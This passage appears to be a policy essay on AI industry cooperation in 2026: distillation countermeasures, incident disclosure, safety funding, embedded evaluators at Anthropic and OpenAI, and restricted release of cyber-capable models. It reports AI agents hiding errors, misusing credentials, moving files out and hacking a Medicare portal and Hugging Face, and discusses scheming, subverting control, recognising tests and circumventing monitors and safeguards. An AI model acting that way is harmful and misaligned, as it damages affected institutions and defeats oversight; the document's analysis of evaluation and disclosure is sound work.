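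In February the Forum planned to try the exchange with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. It also wants to explore sharing with governments. Each new participant would extend the protection to more models, but would also make leaks more likely and trust among members harder.

### Joint action against distillation

In spring 2026, three members began using the Forum to counter unauthorised distillation, which threatens their businesses as well as safety. Distillation means using a large "teacher" model to train a smaller, cheaper "student". Companies routinely do this with their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission.

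Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that, according to Anthropic, they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could also produce. Commercial go-betweens ran the accounts, and one network managed more than 20,000 at once. It mixed the copying with unrelated requests to make the pattern harder to see. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

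On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to a reprint, The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

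Sharing could help because a network that loses its accounts at one company can move to the next. If Anthropic describes the traces a network leaves, Google can look for them among its customers. It is unclear how much copying sharing has prevented. The article in Just Security describes the companies' technical defences as little more than triage, because the copiers have a lot to gain and almost nothing to lose. It calls for US sanctions against the three developers, with an exception for talks on AI safety.

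This may protect safety, because a student model can learn a teacher's abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who wants to copy a model's programming skill collects thousands of its answers to programming problems, and few of these show the model refusing a dangerous request. The filters and monitoring that a company runs around its model don't carry over either. In *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, the Forum warns that such copies may keep strong coding abilities while having learned little of the original's safety training. If the copier then releases the student as an open-weight model, nobody can ban a user or withdraw the model. Meserole told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without also working against this kind of copying.

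**The joint effort may protect the companies' market position.** Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, and companies such as Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with them. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the effort as a defence of the American companies' commercial edge. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and companies that keep their models closed stand to benefit if such models face more scrutiny, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

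The companies' own rules support the commercial reading. The policy researcher Helen Toner testified to the US Senate that people in the field largely accept distillation by outside researchers as long as it does not produce a commercial competitor, though she was describing common practice, not defending it (Toner 2026). Anthropic's ban on building competing products applies equally to careful copies with good safeguards and to careless ones. If safety were the only concern, the rules would distinguish between them.

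Still, a commercial motive doesn't rule out a real danger. The safety argument is strongest when a developer copies dangerous abilities and gives the result away without safeguards. It is weaker when the copy is a business chatbot or the developer adds its own safeguards. Outsiders also can't easily measure how much a student model gains from any one campaign.

Blocking copying could make the race either more or less dangerous. Easy copying makes being first less profitable, so blocking it may give the leaders more reason to hurry. But copying also helps those behind catch up, and in several of the models of AI races, close competitors take more risks.

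The distillation case is encouraging but limited evidence about cooperation more generally. Three fierce competitors pooled sensitive information, which required legal and technical arrangements already in place under the 2025 agreement. But each expected to benefit, so they had much less reason to hold back than a company that must tell its rivals about its own model's failures.

### Private warnings and public disclosure

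In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | All the time | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| **Who takes part** | Companies, researchers and governments inform each other | Usually a company informs an authority | The affected company acts, with outside help if needed |
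| **Purpose** | To learn and prevent harm | To let authorities oversee the industry | To contain the harm and recover |

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's computers. Its developer responds by shutting the agent down and helping the hospital find out what the agent accessed. The developer also reports the event to the authority named in law. It shares information by telling other developers how the agent got past its restrictions, so that they can check their own agents. A company can do any one of these well and neglect the others.

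The Forum worries that badly designed reporting laws could discourage voluntary sharing. If telling a rival about a near miss created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would tell their rivals less. The Forum also wants precise definitions of what counts as an incident, and deadlines that leave time for a thorough analysis. These are reasonable points, but they come from an association of the companies that would have to report. The Forum's concern about hasty deadlines should also be weighed against what happens when a company takes too long.

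In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published six cases of its models misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). The cases involved unreleased models during training and testing. Some of the models hid errors, misused login credentials or moved files onto the internet, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in all, most of them from May or June.

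The case that drew the most anger began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). He raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

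On 6 October, Altman said OpenAI would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (2026). Ten days later, the company disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

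The Forum's channel could not have solved the Australian government's problem, because the government is not a member and the agreement covers warnings between companies, not warnings to people a model has harmed. OpenAI needed to tell Australia quickly that an agent had been inside the government's systems, even if OpenAI could not yet explain why. A deadline for a short first notice, with the full analysis later, would address much of the Forum's objection to hurried reports.

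Public disclosure also reaches developers outside the Forum and lets outsiders check some of what a company says. Anyone can count OpenAI's cases, compare their dates and see how long the company took to publish them, which outsiders can't do for the warnings that Forum members exchange. But publishing a jailbreak that still works would be worse than sharing it privately, because attackers could use it before other companies had fixed their models. Security researchers usually tell the makers of the software first and the public later, and AI companies could do the same.

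OpenAI's openness also has a drawback that private sharing mostly avoids. A company that publishes 19 failures looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes none, even if the rival has had as many. Askell and colleagues call this high exposure. If customers and politicians punish the company for disclosing, its competitors will learn to keep quiet. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident, honest developers would lose less by disclosing, and the public could compare companies fairly.

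### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members also pay for research that any developer can use. Its four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum's annual report puts the fund at $12 million, while *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the same month, puts it at "over $10 million".

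The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000 each. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals, an average of about $470,000 each. Apollo Research, funded in that round, is building monitors that look for scheming by an AI agent without needing access to the model's inner workings. FAR.AI, which later tested the companies' safeguards, also received a grant. Other projects deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and groups of AI agents that work together.

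The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virology lab work. Many include photographs or microscope images, so a model can't rely only on textbook knowledge. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. As of December 2025 it had not released them, because a review first had to establish whether publishing them would be dangerous.

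Shared tests like these are a modest form of cooperation. Companies don't each have to write their own, and their results become easier to compare. No company has to reveal anything about its models or hold back a product.

The fund is less independent than it was. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it at first but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The Forum then took over, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. So an association that AI companies finance and oversee now chooses who receives money to study the risks of those companies' models. A researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to avoid embarrassing the members, although there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since the second round supported organisations that test the companies critically. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent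 obstacles to safety research.

The UK government's AI Security Institute leads a larger fund, the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million, and its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the UK government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, bringing the total to £27 million, roughly three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's pledge of £5.6 million was larger than either of the Forum's two rounds. The Alignment Project focuses on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, whereas much of the Forum's money has gone into measuring dangerous abilities. Because a government institute runs the project, companies can contribute without choosing who studies them.

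Both funds are tiny compared with what the companies spend on development. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million to train, which many people found astonishingly low, and the Forum's two rounds of grants together come to about one and a half times that. American frontier developers invest billions of dollars in computing power for training, according to the article in Just Security, and $1 billion is about 83 times the whole $12 million fund. These figures leave out the companies' own safety research, but the companies have so far spent very little on the kind of work the joint funds support, which outsiders carry out and rivals can use.

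## Letting outside evaluators work inside the company

Outsiders can't check most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members tell each other. An external evaluator can check a company's claims and publish the result, but only as far as the company lets it look. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, with access to unreleased models and internal records, and OpenAI later did the same.

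### What each level of access can show

Anyone can test the public product, and Lynch and colleagues needed only ordinary access to catch Gemini 3.1 Pro tampering with an experiment. But these tests happen after the model is on sale, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have helped.

Early access lets an evaluator test a model while the company can still change it. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Evaluators often get little time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Scheming research*. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to measure the upper limit of its abilities, so METR also relied on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

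A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. Suppose the public version refuses to explain a step in making a virus. If the version without safeguards gets the step wrong, a jailbreak would gain an attacker little, but if it gets the step right, only the safeguards keep the explanation from an attacker. Testing this version matters most for open-weight models and models that someone might steal, because anyone who has the trained parameters can remove the safeguards.

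Even so, a test of the finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Companies use new models internally long before release, and a misaligned one could do harm during that period, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose at a much earlier stage of development than outside testers usually see.

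Access to internal documents and staff can fill some of these gaps. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Evaluators who depend on answers have to trust the people who give them. If evaluators can use the company's systems themselves, they can look for records that nobody thought to mention.

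### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On 15 October, the company said it had started with METR, a nonprofit (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require narrow redactions of sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes.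 METR is allowed to tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it; otherwise, readers could not tell whether the evidence for a finding was weak or had been redacted.

Under older, stricter terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, but it redacted nothing.

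Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, government staff who work inside large banks. The working conditions are similar, but METR has less power. A bank examiner represents a regulator that can demand records and order changes, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only investigate and publish.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

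### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising the same kind of access. On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented its agreements with them as part of its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, which sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for bringing in auditors. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

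| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Similar to an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff, for four months | Two reports; limits on using what staff say |
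| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during one large training run | Model versions and records from that run | Redactions and delays possible |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A few models and selected tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

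Apollo Research's team of six will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow OpenAI to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

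Those terms also restrict how Apollo Research can use conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check. Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo Research from publishing a misunderstanding, but also gives OpenAI some control over whether undocumented, embarrassing facts are published.

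Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starts its six weeks in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction is serious because Apollo Research expects some of the worst dangers to arise from internal use, and outsiders have the fewest other ways to find out about dangers there.

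Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own case, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

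### What evaluators have found inside

The first results of METR's deeper access to Anthropic came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

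METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

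In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic on this point.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to METR's *Updates*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

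In a May review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

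No evaluator working inside a company appears to have stopped or delayed a release, and none of these arrangements gives an evaluator the power to do so.

### The dispute over redactions

In its November assessment, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the October review under the older terms, but it removed nothing. It probably redacted more in November because the evaluators had by then seen much more that Anthropic had reason to withhold.

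Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since an account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

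METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who can't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

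Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When an accountant approves a company's books, readers know roughly which rules the accountant applied. AI safety has no such rules yet, and Cotra argues that researchers can't develop them if the public sees only the evaluators' judgment and not the evidence behind it.

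Asking a narrower question can reduce the need for trust. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, a developer might claim that its models have never attempted subversion in internal use. A single clear case in the records would disprove this, and an evaluator could report the case without publishing the records. Verifying the claim is much harder, because a search that finds no cases may have missed some.

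Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that a company could train its next model on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores how cryptography and special hardware could let each side keep its secrets during a test. Working inside the company makes the evaluators' secrets harder to protect, since the tests may have to run on the company's machines.

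### How independent the evaluators are

METR runs on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it does not need a company's fees to survive, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

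The other two have closer commercial or financial links to the industry. Apollo Research has received a grant from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

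Social ties can bias evaluators, as money can. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

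The last objection is the hardest to answer. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money from the company. The record so far is encouraging, since METR sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and had much deeper access by the autumn. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both its May and November reviews that the catastrophic risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

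A company that ended the arrangement after such a report would at least attract attention. That protection would be stronger if the company could not easily find a more lenient evaluator. Few organisations now have the skills, and METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. More evaluators would make it easier to spread the work and to check one team's judgment against another's, but would also give companies more chance to choose a lenient one.

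### Why rivals benefit from a shared evaluator

Amodei called this kind of access "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down. The stag hunt shows why. In the first version of that game, Firm A had to think Firm B at least 50% likely to be careful. Suppose it puts the chance at only 40%, so it plans to rush. An evaluator then reports that Firm B is careful. If the evaluator would always pass a careful firm, but would also pass a rushing firm 30% of the time by mistake, A's estimate rises to

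0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.69

and A is now better off being careful. If the evaluator would pass 80% of rushing firms, the estimate rises only to about 0.45, and A still rushes. A lenient evaluator therefore does little for cooperation, even if every firm it examines gets a good report. The firms have a reason of their own to want a strict one.

An evaluator that works with several firms can also hold them to the same standard. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. METR assessed the companies as a whole instead of a single new model, and planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

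Each company approved which of its secrets METR could publish. This made taking part safer, but it also makes it harder for the public to compare companies, as with voluntary incident reports. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part, so their rivals have no comparable check on them.

An evaluator that works with several competitors also holds secrets from each of them. A serious leak could give one company's methods to its rivals, and would probably make all of them less willing to let evaluators in. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

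## Project Glasswing: giving a powerful model to defenders first

No outside evaluator can yet block a release, so each company decides who gets a new model and when. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

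The extra time from a staged release like this helps only if someone uses it to prepare. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gave its participants the task of finding and fixing security flaws in important software before attackers had an AI model that could find the same flaws.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, but the model programmed so well that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within weeks, it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated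 tests had run five million times.

Defenders and attackers can both use such a discovery, so it matters who makes it first. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it had no safeguards strong enough to let the public use the model for defence without helping attackers. It therefore gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on.

The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

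Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, code that anyone can read and reuse and that volunteers often maintain. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so Anthropic was sharing its best model with competitors. OpenAI was not among the named partners. Anthropic gave up public sales but kept a group of large customers who would eventually pay, so it probably lost less than it would have by keeping the model entirely internal, as companies sometimes do with models they think unsafe. A restricted release has fairly low exposure, in Askell and colleagues' terms. But every rival learned from the announcement what was now possible, which is the drawback Ding describes.

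### How a flaw gets fixed

Partners scan and repair their own code, while Anthropic scans open-source software. When Anthropic finds a suspected flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic follows the industry's usual practice of publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If the maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. If there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish in seven days.

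Until then, Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding, a code calculated from its text. The hash doesn't reveal the finding, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they match it.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

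Open-source projects have fixed far fewer of their flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the counts of reports and patches for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The November counts include flaws found by several Claude models.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
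| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws. If maintainers receive ten reports, fix two in two weeks and have the other eight open after six months, the average would still be two weeks.

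By November, all 1,596 flaws in the table's May count were past the 90-day limit. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, 967 would still have been open. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true number of patches may be higher.

Companies fix flaws faster when the code is their own. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. For open-source software, the slow part is now checking the findings, reporting them and writing the patches, which people still have to do.

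### What happened as other models improved

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

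A week later, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse. When a user asked it for help with risky security work, the system passed the request to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with key safeguards removed, and only selected defenders could use it, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

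On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method revealed only minor flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

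Trusted US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while defenders elsewhere remained without a tool that Anthropic had urged them to rely on. Wider access returned around the end of June, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government earlier access to its models.

It is hard to say how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denies that it was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results don't settle this, because they compare Mythos Preview with an older Claude model. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, which is better evidence of a lead, at least in carrying out attacks.

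### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI began with a different approach. In April 2026 it offered a security version of GPT-5.4 to thousands of developers, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, as Neowin reports. In May it described three levels of access in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026):

- **GPT-5.5** was the ordinary public model, with standard safeguards.
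- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber** refused fewer requests from defenders whose identity OpenAI had checked. They could use it to review code, study malicious software or test whether a patch worked.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** refused least. OpenAI gave it to a smaller group for work such as authorised tests of an organisation's defences, with stricter identity checks and account controls.

Suppose a hospital's security team wants to test whether a patch has closed a known flaw. The ordinary model may refuse to help with part of the test because it can't distinguish the team from an attacker. With trusted access, the team can get that help, and OpenAI knows whom to hold responsible if someone misuses the account.

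The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than the public model. OpenAI was mainly restricting what the model would do, whereas Anthropic was restricting access to the model itself. The two approaches have since become more alike, as Anthropic has released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and OpenAI has limited its strongest security model to a small group.

That model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its safety framework, up from "High" for the previous version, according to *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla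 considered highly severe, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them.

Two competitors adopted similar restrictions without signing an agreement. Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI was probably already planning its own programme, since it had one running within weeks of Glasswing's launch. Both companies also had a commercial reason to restrict access this way, because they could still sell their strongest models to selected customers.

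### Who gets protected first

Choosing who gets access to a model gives AI companies a new kind of power. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A hospital or small bank outside the programme had to wait, even if attackers were just as interested in attacking it.

Anthropic answers that it chose organisations whose software protects many others. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, the fix can protect a small business that has never heard of Glasswing. This is a good reason to start with shared software, but such fixes do less for an organisation that runs its own software.

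Early access also has commercial value, because a model that competitors can't use may help CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell more security products. Since June, OpenAI has let approved security companies build its models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic began similar work in August. It argues that this is the fastest way to reach hospitals and utilities, which already depend on these companies' products.

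In these products, a customer can receive a patch or a security alert but can't give the model other instructions. That is safer than direct access, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), so Anthropic can serve more people. But the complaint about competition remains, since Anthropic still decides which vendors get the model.

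Subsidies narrow the gap for organisations that can't pay. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. These sums are less generous than they look, because credits for a company's own models cost it less than the same amount in cash and may win it future customers.

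When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Security teams that want Claude Mythos 5.2, the current restricted model, still apply to Anthropic. Existing Glasswing members are each moving into one of the three access levels Anthropic introduced in October.

### Overloaded maintainers

A bug report creates work for whoever receives it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

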